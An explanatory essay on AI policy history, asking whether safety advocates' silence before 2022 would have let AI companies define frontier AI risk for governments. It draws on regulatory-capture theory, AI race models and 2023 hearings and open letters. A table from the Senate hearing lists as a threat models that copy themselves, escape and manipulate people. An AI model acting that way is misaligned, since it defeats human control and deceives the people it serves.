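# Would silence from safety advocates let AI companies define frontier AI risk for governments?

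## Background and the reasons for keeping quiet, to 2022

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers think that these models or their successors could kill or permanently disempower humanity, which is known as extinction risk. For years, many people who took this risk seriously avoided pressing it on governments. They feared that a minister who heard that AI might overpower humanity would mainly conclude that AI was powerful and try to build it first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of them began to speak out, and in 2023 they published open letters and met with Congress. One justification was that governments would hear about the danger anyway, and that if independent people stayed quiet, only the companies would explain what it was and what to do about it. Critics replied that talk of extinction itself served those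 companies by diverting attention from harms AI already causes, advertising their products and inviting rules that would shut out rivals.

One side feared starting an AI race, while the other feared letting the industry write its own rules. Economists had analyzed the second risk long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Discussions of it usually start with the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now commonly associate the two.

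Stigler argued that an industry can use the state's unique power to coerce in four ways: it can take a subsidy, keep out new firms, weaken substitutes for its product, or have officials fix prices. A subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while control over entry does not have this drawback, so he predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek to control entry. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline to start since 1938, and trucking, where the number of licensed carriers fell even though truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate licences. He also ran a small statistical test on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the road. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where long rail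 hauls meant that trucks and trains competed less. Those three factors accounted for about half the variation between states for four-wheeled trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

Stigler thought that informed voters, if asked directly, would reject the oil import quotas of his day, which cost Americans some five billion dollars a year. No such vote is held because voting on every question of this kind would be far too expensive. Voters instead give their representatives wide discretion, and the industry deals with the representatives.

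The theory has exceptions, some of which Stigler noted himself. Heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards plainly hurt the makers. Capture also need not favour the largest firms, because small firms tend to gain more from politics than their size would earn them in a market. Under the 1959 quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. A critic in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, thinks the words "as a rule" are far too strong. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a rule can do good on balance and still burden small firms more than large ones. Proving a drug safe and effective is expensive, for example, and an established company can bear the expense more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms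 of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but they also drove many small banks out of business.

An industry may be able to get its way without money or favours. Another essay, in ProMarket (2021), describes Stigler's politicians as standing between ignorant, unorganised consumers and well-informed, organised producers, and with a new technology that gap can be extreme. Suppose a ministry wants to limit a danger in a product that only the maker has examined. Officials have to ask the maker what the product can do, which measurements would detect the danger, and how much of it is too much. Even if the maker answers honestly, from its own tests, the resulting rule will look a lot like what the maker does already, and few people outside will know enough to say what is missing. The later worry about silence is mostly about this kind of influence, which economists would attribute to information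 asymmetry, since the company knows things about its models that a regulator cannot find out without it. Studies of AI lobbying have since begun to look for the effect.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added people with moral motives to the account of who supports regulation. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had reviewed costly regulations for the White House's price-stability council in the 1970s. He had expected businesses to welcome his help in removing the rules, but industry representatives did not always oppose them, and some were afraid he would succeed. He explained this with an example from the American South, where Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they remove legal competition on Sundays. Regulators also like a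 closing law because it is easy to administer. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory crude, though by then others had applied it to subjects ranging from antitrust to trade agreements.

The two groups need not meet, and neither has to lie, so the theory is awkward to use as an accusation. Even if a bootlegger supports a law, the Baptists may still be right about drink, and the law may still reduce drinking. But the bootlegger's support is a reason to read the law closely and ask which version of it each supporter would accept. Baptists, for example, would presumably also want the police to pursue bootleggers on Sundays.

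### The five parts of a risk definition

Reading the law closely means looking at how it defines the danger. *Defining Risk* (Fischhoff, Watson and Hope, 1984) called creating such a definition "a political act", because it expresses the definers' values. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote, "Whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution to the problem".

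A rule's definition of frontier AI risk has five parts: the threats the rule names, the threshold at which it applies, the test, who runs the test, and what happens if a model fails. For example, a rule might apply to any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The developer would have to run a trial with novices to find out whether the model gives them real help in making a pathogen. If it does, the developer could not release the model until it had fixed the problem.

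Aster, Birch and Cobalt are invented firms. Aster used 3 × 10²⁶ operations on a model that helps novices make pathogens. Birch used only 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but used them more efficiently, and its model helps just as much. Cobalt used 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a model that can answer textbook questions but is no help in a laboratory. Cobalt's model also unfairly marks down older job applicants. Each row below changes only one part of the rule.

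| The rule | Aster | Birch | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | Tests, must hold back | Outside the rule | Tests, may release |
| Threat: unfair hiring instead of pathogens | Tests, may release | Outside the rule | Tests, must hold back |
| Threshold: 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶ | Tests, must hold back | Tests, must hold back | Tests, may release |
| Test: a textbook quiz instead of a trial with novices | Tests, must hold back | Outside the rule | Tests, must hold back |
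| Tester: a state laboratory instead of the developer | Waits, must hold back | Outside the rule | Waits, may release |
| Consequence: publish the result instead of holding back | Publishes and releases | Outside the rule | Publishes and releases |

The change of tester seems to matter little here only because the facts are so clear. With a borderline model, the result depends heavily on how many attempts the novices get, how hard the tester tries to get the knowledge out of the model, and whether anyone repeats a trial that came out badly. The firm would make all of those decisions itself.

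There is a respectable safety argument for each of these changes, and each also changes who bears the costs. Aster would gain from the lower threshold, which would cover Birch, and from a duty only to publish, and its staff might sincerely favour both. To judge whether the threshold is in the right place, an official has to know what Birch's model can do. If the only people who can tell her work for Aster or Birch, that is enough for capture through information to occur.

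### The case for discretion

The people who kept quiet took much of the vocabulary for their reasons from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2009), in *Information Hazards*, a draft of an article published in 2011, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. One type he lists is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea can raise the risk from it even when the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to do it and does not know which will work best. If he sees others anxiously discussing defences against engineered viruses, he learns where to look, even if the discussion reveals no secrets.

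Bostrom catalogued such harms but did not estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. He hoped that studying existential risks reduces them on balance. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information backfire, because concealment suggests that there is something worth concealing. For example, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, and made it a bestseller. Bostrom's catalogue also helps to explain why researchers may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Some topics attract cranks, so serious researchers avoid them, which Bostrom called a signalling hazard.

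Bostrom's later work on AI is only partly a case for secrecy, though it is sometimes read as one. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he considered what would happen if developers shared more of their code, science and capabilities. More teams would then be close to the front. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months after everything else works. A developer with a long lead can spend the six months, but one with close rivals would lose its lead by pausing, perhaps to the least careful of them. This is an argument against publishing methods. Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals, and he thought it desirable for outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans. His argument gives worried outsiders no reason to keep their concerns from governments.

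Brian Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) proposed that charities consider funding work against a race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A friend warned him that if the idea of such a race became well known, governments might take it seriously and start earlier. Tomasik found some support for this concern in an account from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed advanced AI with cadets and staff at West Point. They doubted that the US military would ever try to prevent it, because a foreign power might then build it first.

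Tomasik took the point seriously enough to suggest that, if necessary, one could promote international cooperation without saying why. But his gut feeling was that talking was "not too risky". He reasoned that films had already made powerful AI familiar, and that governments could not design verification for a technology nobody had described to them. Governments warned decades ahead might also negotiate, whereas a surprised government would panic. He had never heard anyone but this one friend object to public talk of arms races. Still, he invoked what Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can release a piece of information, the person most optimistic about releasing it decides for everyone. Someone who takes this seriously may stay silent out of deference to colleagues they think are too cautious.

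### A model of races and information

Emery, Park and Trager (2022) modelled this worry, or something close to it, mathematically in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2022 draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that developed in Oxford. The finished version is *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

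Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with some capability *x*, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With *m* at 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning, and with *m* at 20 it gives 88 percent. The winner then uses the technology. With probability *s* it works; otherwise a disaster leaves both states with nothing. A successful winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η (enmity) measures how much a state minds the other's victory. Every state therefore has to trade a better chance of winning against a better chance that winning is worth something.

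The model covers three cases. If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level, and the race is never more dangerous than when each privately knows its own. With private knowledge, a strong state can be careful, while a weak one cuts corners on safety because it suspects that it is behind. When both capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between them. A state that sees it is hopelessly behind has little reason to take risks, so the leader can be more careful, but two states that see they are level will both take risks. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the gap divided by the enmity η, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1 and hence a 90 percent chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.9 gives a safety level of 1 and no chance of disaster.

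Whether public knowledge helps thus depends on decisiveness. In the main simulation, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. This result corrected an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which the best performer always won and public information looked worse whenever enmity was high.

Emery-Xu and colleagues took historical cases from the Cold War. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In fact, by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American number had passed 1,000, a build-up that accurate public figures might have prevented. With Sputnik, however, public proof that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead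 set off the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also recall Albert Einstein, whose case is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone deciding whether to alert a government. He alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb in 1939, but said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail.

However, the model does not settle that decision, because the information it considers is about rivals' capabilities. It assumes that both states already know the technology exists and can cause a disaster, and that both are already in the race. The authors list this among their assumptions and suggest a version in which a state may stay out. The model therefore leaves out a government's decision to enter the race, which is what worried Tomasik's friend. Its finding that risk generally rises with decisiveness still applies. Persuading states that progress will be fast and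 certain can make them less careful, so the authors warned against unfounded hype. They gave the excitement over large language models as an example, though it has proved better founded than they supposed.

### Advice and doubts in 2022

In December 2022, a set of recommendations for people working on AI governance explicitly suggested avoiding publicity about AGI risk among the general public, and attached a figure of 60 percent to the suggestion. The reasoning was that it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful, so a campaign to raise awareness might bring governments into the race sooner.

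The figure expressed the authors' confidence that the advice suited a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 better than one in which it arrives later. It did not measure the likelihood that silence was right or the share of people who favoured it. The authors thought that if AGI arrived later, governments would find out about it anyway. The advice applied only while governments knew little about AGI. Once the subject was under discussion, talking about accidents was probably a good strategy. The advice was also about speaking to the public, and in the argument that followed, the lead author was happy for people to raise the risks with scientists.

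One reader, a novelist with a forthcoming book on the subject, objected that anyone able to build AGI must already be trying. The lead author replied that hardly anyone in industry or government had known what was going on before ChatGPT, and put the chance at 50% that France's president would already be racing to build AGI if he understood what it would change. Misuse was the easiest danger to grasp, and a government that fears misuse by China has more reason to build AGI first than one that fears accidents, unless the latter thinks it is more competent than everyone else.

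The same recommendations rated work inside and with the companies highly, again for the shorter timetable, giving 85 percent to promoting a security mindset among developers and 75 percent to corporate governance. They gave 70 percent to the view that national policy would have no strong positive effect before 2030, on the grounds that governments are slow, whereas some of the leading laboratories had governance staff who were sincerely worried. This is directly relevant to the later complaint, because discretion towards the public went together with closer engagement with the companies. That may have been sensible if legislation was hopeless, but it left few people outside the companies practised in explaining the problem to a legislator.

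Safety advocates also had reasons for restraint unrelated to AI races. They had few policies to propose, because researchers disagreed about which would help, and it seemed natural to wait for a list of good ones before seeking support. Many expected to do the outreach badly, since extinction by machine sounds like science fiction, and people who first heard a poor version of the argument might then dismiss a better one. Frightened voters might demand useless or harmful rules. If one political party took up the cause, the other might oppose it by reflex. Some people also valued their friendships with AI researchers, and thought that calls for regulation would make enemies of the people whose caution mattered most.

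There is less written evidence of this silence than later accounts suggest. The record contains arguments for discretion by particular people, and Tomasik credited the one he described to a friend and mostly rejected it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, agreed that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo", but on the idea of slowing AI down, which is a narrower subject than extinction. She also stressed that she saw only her own corner of a large community. Meanwhile, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* had been published, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, was already talking to the United Nations, American agencies and the European Commission, though mainly about nearer risks. The claim that a whole community deliberately kept extinction risk from governments comes largely from participants' recollections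 since 2022. They often offered these while explaining why they had changed their minds, which gave them some reason to remember the silence as more complete than it was.

### Early dissent

By 2022, some people had already said that the silence was a mistake. An essay that year argued for wider communication about AGI without delay. Products such as the image generator DALL-E 2 would soon be part of ordinary life, so the first story most people heard about AI might be an enthusiastic one, and it is easier to persuade people who have no opinion than to change their minds later. The author also feared that a company would promote a "safety policy" that did little about existential risk, and that a newly worried public would support it. To prevent this, the essay proposed a board of recognised experts who would rate policies independently and in public. It contained most of the argument for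 independent voices that was made in 2023. The author acknowledged that outreach risked ridicule, partisanship and a faster race, and proposed using focus groups and small pilots to address these dangers. Researchers the author consulted at several institutes and at Google thought outreach was broadly a good idea if someone could do it responsibly, which is hard to reconcile with a firm rule of silence.

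Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote that people talked as if AI were an arms race without checking the payoffs. In a plain arms race, building costs 1 unit and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10, so building is always the better choice. If there is also a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10 when anybody builds, each player does best by doing what the other does. A player who builds alone can expect −1, compared with 0 if both stay out, so neither has a reason to begin. If the other player is building anyway, joining in gives an expected −6, compared with −10 for staying out.

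Her numbers are arbitrary, as she says, but they imply two thresholds for *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only while *p* is below 45 percent. If a rival builds, building too gives −1 − 10*p* and staying out gives −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90 percent. Below 45 percent this is an ordinary arms race, and above 90 percent nobody should build, whatever the other does. In between, two players who trust each other can both stay out. A warning that convinces governments of the danger raises their estimate of *p* and moves them towards restraint, but one that convinces them only of AI's power makes the prize look larger and moves them towards building. Most of the disagreement about speaking up is about which message a government would take away.

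Later models differ on whether a greater risk of catastrophe deters racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), pausing becomes a state's best response once the risk passes a threshold that depends on how far apart the rivals are. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger shared risk does not deter the race, because the catastrophe hits every player whoever causes it and its harm therefore cancels out of each player's decision. Grace's game has elements of both results. A player facing a rival who is certain to build has the same expected loss from doom whether or not it joins, so its only reason for restraint is the shrinking chance of enjoying the prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two firms race perpetually when risk is low but not when it is high, and that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can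 hide what they have built for a while before deploying it. None of these models includes a player who learns of the danger for the first time.

Grace also responded to the objection that regulators understand too little about AI to regulate it well. She answered that regulators who know little about a broad field routinely slow it down, usually unintentionally, because obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it run well. This is a good answer for someone who wants only delay, and it makes the wording of a rule matter less, but it does not help an official who wants to stop dangerous models and allow most others. Such an official needs a threshold and a test, and at the end of 2022 most of the people who could have proposed them worked for the companies or usually talked mainly to them.

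## 2023: public warnings and the case for independent voices

After ChatGPT, officials began asking about AI without prompting from safety advocates. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said the Senate could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness" (*Oversight of A.I.*, printed 2024). People who had worried for years about drawing governments' attention to AI now had to decide what to tell them.

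### Two public statements and a resignation

The first big warning came in March, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported that the letter demanded a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify one. By 5 May the number had reached 27,565. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Some worked at AI companies, including three researchers at Google DeepMind and the chief executive of Stability AI.

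The letter's signatories wrote that choices such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They wanted laboratories and independent experts to draw up safety protocols together during the pause, with outside experts auditing and overseeing those protocols. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories said that point had come.

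Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an indefinite halt with the group PauseAI, said in a later interview, *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, that the institute would never have published the letter if it had listened to the safety community. She thinks polls soon showed that the public was readier than that community believed. No pause followed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian six months after the letter that he had not expected one, because the companies were competing too intensely, though he felt many of their leaders privately wanted one.

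On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and another Turing Award winner, announced that he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying he left to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He denied leaving to criticise the company and said it had acted responsibly. He is a better example of the problem than a whistleblower would be, because he thought his job affected what he could say even though he had no grievance.

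The second public statement came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributes the warning to "Top AI Scientists" in its headline, while The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* attributes it to industry leaders. Both descriptions were accurate, because the more than 350 signatories included executives, researchers and engineers. Advocates could now tell sceptical officials that even the companies' own chiefs admitted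 the danger, though critics could ask why the chiefs were so willing to admit it.

One likely reason is that signing committed them to very little. Of the five parts of a risk definition, the sentence supplied only the threat. It had no threshold, test, tester or consequence, so a chief executive could sign it without accepting any limit on his company. The March letter had a threshold (anything more powerful than GPT-4) and a consequence (no training for six months), and the institute's list of its prominent signatories does not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. The vagueness also suited the organisers, who, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, wanted to open up discussion and let experts see how many others took the most severe risks seriously.

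### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Two weeks before he signed, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus later observed that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he still did not mention extinction.

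A senator interpreted one of the field's most alarming warnings as a concern about employment. He was corrected by the witness without a company, not by the company's chief executive.

The senators pressed all three witnesses to say what a law should contain. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked what each would do as king or queen for a day, and Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Altman to define the systems a law should cover. Across the morning, the witnesses' answers amounted to three different definitions of the risk.

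| Part of the definition | Altman, OpenAI | Montgomery, IBM | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Models that copy themselves and escape, manipulate people or help create new biological agents | Harmful uses, such as misinformation in elections, and bias | Persuasive lies, bad medical advice and cybercrime, with long-term risks to follow |
| Threshold | Capability, or computing power as an easier substitute | High-risk uses, whatever the technology | Release to a very large public, for example 100 million people |
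| Test | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Impact assessments | A case that the benefits outweigh the harms |
| Tester | A new agency and independent auditors | The company, under existing regulators | An agency and independent scientists |
| Consequence | Loss of licence | Liability, and bans on some uses | No release, or recall |

Altman and Marcus both wanted a new agency, licences and outside review. Marcus also wanted two things Altman had not asked for. He wanted companies to reveal what they trained their models on ("I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not") and independent scientists to examine systems before release. He said that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should, given the money at stake. Asked later about the dangers of creating an agency, he named regulatory capture, in which officials appear to act but only burden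 the small firms. Hawley thought this was the usual outcome. He said that for a hundred years agencies had been falling under the control of the interests they regulate, and he proposed letting injured people sue instead.

Altman offered to send Kennedy's office a list of tests that a model should have to pass. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job, and when Kennedy asked who else would be qualified, he offered to send recommendations. Kennedy wanted plain answers, and within a minute or so he had invited the head of a company to supply the tests and to run the regulator or recommend others who could. Altman need not have been seeking this influence.

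### Wasil's meetings with congressional staff

That month Akash Wasil began meeting with congressional staffers. He described the meetings later in 2023 in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He was working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety and helping it respond to a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department. He wondered what policymakers would think of his ideas for licensing frontier AI, so he asked others in the field, but the vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff.

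He consulted between 10 and 20 people before going. Most said the work seemed important and neglected but were unsure about it. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person in AI governance told him not to do it. The centre approved the trip, though the idea was his. Rumours spread afterwards that he had acted unilaterally, and he wished he had written a document beforehand setting out his reasoning, the risks and the names of the people he had consulted.

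Wasil easily got meetings with congressional staff. He sent a short mass email to technology policy staff, mentioning the centre and the request for comments, and had 50 to 70 meetings in May and June. He doubted that any other subject would have got him so many. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants and correspondents, who are mid-level and junior staff. They asked him what a large language model was, how many companies worked on frontier AI, and how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. They also asked about deepfakes. He had expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few had firm views, and some said they were already worried about machines like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. They were glad that somebody was working on the risk, but mostly had no plans to work on it themselves.

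About one office in ten was considering introducing legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. By the end of the trip, Wasil counted roughly four staff members, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings. He believed most of the trip's value came from finding them.

He introduced his subject as "global security risks from advanced AI". Loss of control was part of a longer list of dangers and rarely his main point. He later wished he had emphasised it more, but did not fully explain why he hadn't. When a reader asked about the list, he recalled drawing on an overview by Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, which combined risks that feel "less speculative", such as malicious use, with rogue AI. He also felt that the culture among safety advocates in Washington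 discouraged people from saying plainly what they believed. By the reasoning of 2022, emphasising misuse over loss of control also risked encouraging a race.

Wasil's account is one enthusiastic visitor's recollection, and he knew that staff are polite to everyone. A reader who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 argued that the offices with the least power are the easiest to visit, that their staff are there partly to make visitors feel heard, and that lobbyists write bills with the offices of committee chairs. Wasil agreed that committees were very important. His account is good evidence of what junior staff did not know in the spring of 2023, but weak evidence about whether telling them changed anything.

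### The argument for speaking

The case that independent people should speak to governments depends on five premises:

1. Governments will act on frontier AI whether or not independent people speak to them.
2. Officials do not know enough to define the danger themselves.
3. If nobody else supplies the knowledge, the companies will.
4. The companies have an interest in what the definition says.
5. Independent people can supply something different that officials can use.

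If all five hold, silence leaves governments no less active and makes their rules more like the ones companies would choose.

Governments were paying attention. Blumenthal called the May hearing the first in a series that would write the rules for AI, another Senate committee discussed AI in government that same morning, and Britain soon announced an international summit on AI safety. Several senators said they had failed to act in time on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. This attention was not wholly independent of the advocates, since Hawley asked the witnesses about the pause letter. It was much less certain that the attention would lead to laws. Wasil left Washington impressed by how open-minded staff were, and equally by how many ways a bill can fail. It is safer to assume that governments will do something than that they will legislate, but a company's advice can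 shape an agency's guidance as easily as a statute.

Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, doubted that Congress had the speed or expertise to respond. Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would still "run circles around them" if those agencies lacked scientists of their own. Still, the senators brought ideas and evidence of their own. Blumenthal proposed public scorecards and cited an existing government test of face recognition. Hawley brought a research paper on predicting public opinion with language models. He also proposed letting people sue, which would avoid much of the expertise problem because a court can decide whether a product hurt someone without Congress first deciding which models are dangerous. But lawsuits work only after the harm, so they would be no help against extinction.

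Companies would not have been the only source of advice. The hearing record includes submissions from the Future of Life Institute, two engineering and computing societies, consumer advocates and a member of Alphabet's union. A report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, takes up more than 1,200 pages of the record. Wasil regretted that his own group's response to the Commerce Department was more than 20 pages long. Companies have an advantage over these contributors because they own the models and can answer questions about them quickly. They also get private meetings, and Blumenthal publicly thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting privately.

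The companies had different interests. Montgomery, whose company sells to businesses, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Altman wanted the agency and said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Critics soon argued that licensing would protect those leaders from competition, though Marcus, who sat next to Altman, vouched for his sincerity. Self-interest showed more clearly in Altman's response to the idea of a pause. He said that standards mattered more than a fixed delay, and that he wanted to build on the ones OpenAI had used for GPT-4. He may well have been right, but a regulator who starts from a company's existing practice is unlikely to discover what that practice omits.

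The fifth premise is the weakest. Marcus did tell the senators things the companies did not, including a warning about regulatory capture. Yet he had no better access to GPT-4 than the senators did, so he could suggest questions but not answer them. His independence also did not make him the most alarmed witness. He guessed that AGI might be 50 years away, which already looks far too long, and an official who relied on that estimate would have seen little need to hurry. He had also founded AI companies, so he was only partly an outsider.

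Staff kept asking Wasil for draft legislation, but he had none, and other advocates were in the same position. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), an online discussion, a researcher at an industry laboratory said he had expected the community's requests to grow gradually as more people were persuaded, and would have wanted "huge asks" ready if he had foreseen such a sudden change. An independent adviser who has no bill to offer, and who plays down the danger that he is better placed than a company to warn about, is not yet giving officials much that a company could not.

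The argument is stronger when limited to extinction risk. If the people who feared extinction had stayed quiet, officials would still have heard from many independent voices about fraud, bias and jobs. But they would have heard about extinction mainly from company chiefs, who might have raised it in general terms and left the details for later.

### Who made the argument at the time

In 2023 different people made different parts of this argument. The pause letter objected to leaving decisions to technology executives and called for independent experts to oversee the rules. Marcus went furthest. He told the Senate that governments needed independent scientists to "hold the companies' feet to the fire", and much later in the hearing he warned separately about regulatory capture. However, most of his testimony was about unreliable systems already in use, not extinction, and he told the senators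 that long-term risk was not "where we are right now".

Those who feared extinction usually gave reasons other than countering the companies for speaking out. Hinton wanted freedom to speak, and the Center for AI Safety wanted open discussion. Wasil listed four goals for his trip: to raise awareness of AI risks, learn how offices thought about them, learn their other priorities on AI, and get comments on his proposals. He did not list countering the companies, but he wrote afterwards that when advocates fail to agree on anything, the result favours "the leading labs and unregulated scaling".

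Hendrycks had moved from technical research to outreach in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He recalled two reasons in the online discussion about the community's lack of preparation. He expected Google to start treating AI as a threat to its search engine once models did well enough on a standard test of knowledge, and at a rich person's party he had met well-connected people who were growing anxious. He concluded that a flood of interest was coming, began writing for it, and held back one finished paper until GPT-4 came out. His reasons concerned timing, and he did not mention who would otherwise advise governments.

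An essay from the summer of 2023 came closer to this argument. Its author urged people who had long worked on AI safety to befriend the officials, journalists and academics entering the field, and feared that if they held back, less scrupulous people would take their place in decision-making. But the author did not single out companies as the less scrupulous people, and was at least as worried that newcomers would choose the wrong research.

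The desire to stop companies from defining the danger was therefore real in 2023, but it was one motive among several, and few of the people who had kept quiet put it first. Accounts that make it the main reason for speaking out are partly shaped by hindsight. So are accounts that give a single main reason for the earlier silence. Besides the fear of starting a race, there was a fear of embarrassment. Wasil remembered a belief that anyone who raised extinction with policymakers would "look weird/crazy", though he said he did not know how true it had been.

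### An illustration: speaking and silence before and after ChatGPT

If circumstances changed, the opposite policy could become best, even for someone whose values and fears stayed the same. The numbers below are invented, and only their pattern matters.

Suppose a government that takes AI seriously may join the race to build it, which adds an expected harm of 40. It will also write rules, and flaws in those rules add an expected harm of 30 if only companies advise it, or 10 if independent people do too. A government that pays no attention to AI adds neither kind of harm. Before ChatGPT, advocates who speak raise the chance that the government pays attention from 10 to 30 percent. After ChatGPT, they raise it from 90 to 95 percent.

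| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if advocates stay silent | 0.10 × (40 + 30) = 7 | 0.90 × (40 + 30) = 63 |
| Expected harm if advocates speak | 0.30 × (40 + 10) = 15 | 0.95 × (40 + 10) = 47.5 |
| Racing harm that silence prevents | 8 | 2 |
| Extra harm from flawed rules under silence | 0 | 17.5 |

Silence is better than speaking by 8 before ChatGPT, but speaking is better by 15.5 afterwards. Silence now prevents only a quarter as much racing as before, because AI has already drawn nearly all the attention that silence could have avoided. Silence also does more harm now, because the government is very likely to write rules and will write them without independent advice if advocates stay silent.

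In general, let *q* be the chance of attention under silence and *s* the chance if advocates speak. Let *R* be the harm from racing, *C* the harm from rules that only companies advised on, and *I* the harm from rules that independent people also advised on. Speaking is better when

$$\frac{s}{q} < \frac{R + C}{R + I}$$

With these numbers the right-hand side is 1.4. The left-hand side is 3 before ChatGPT and about 1.06 after it.

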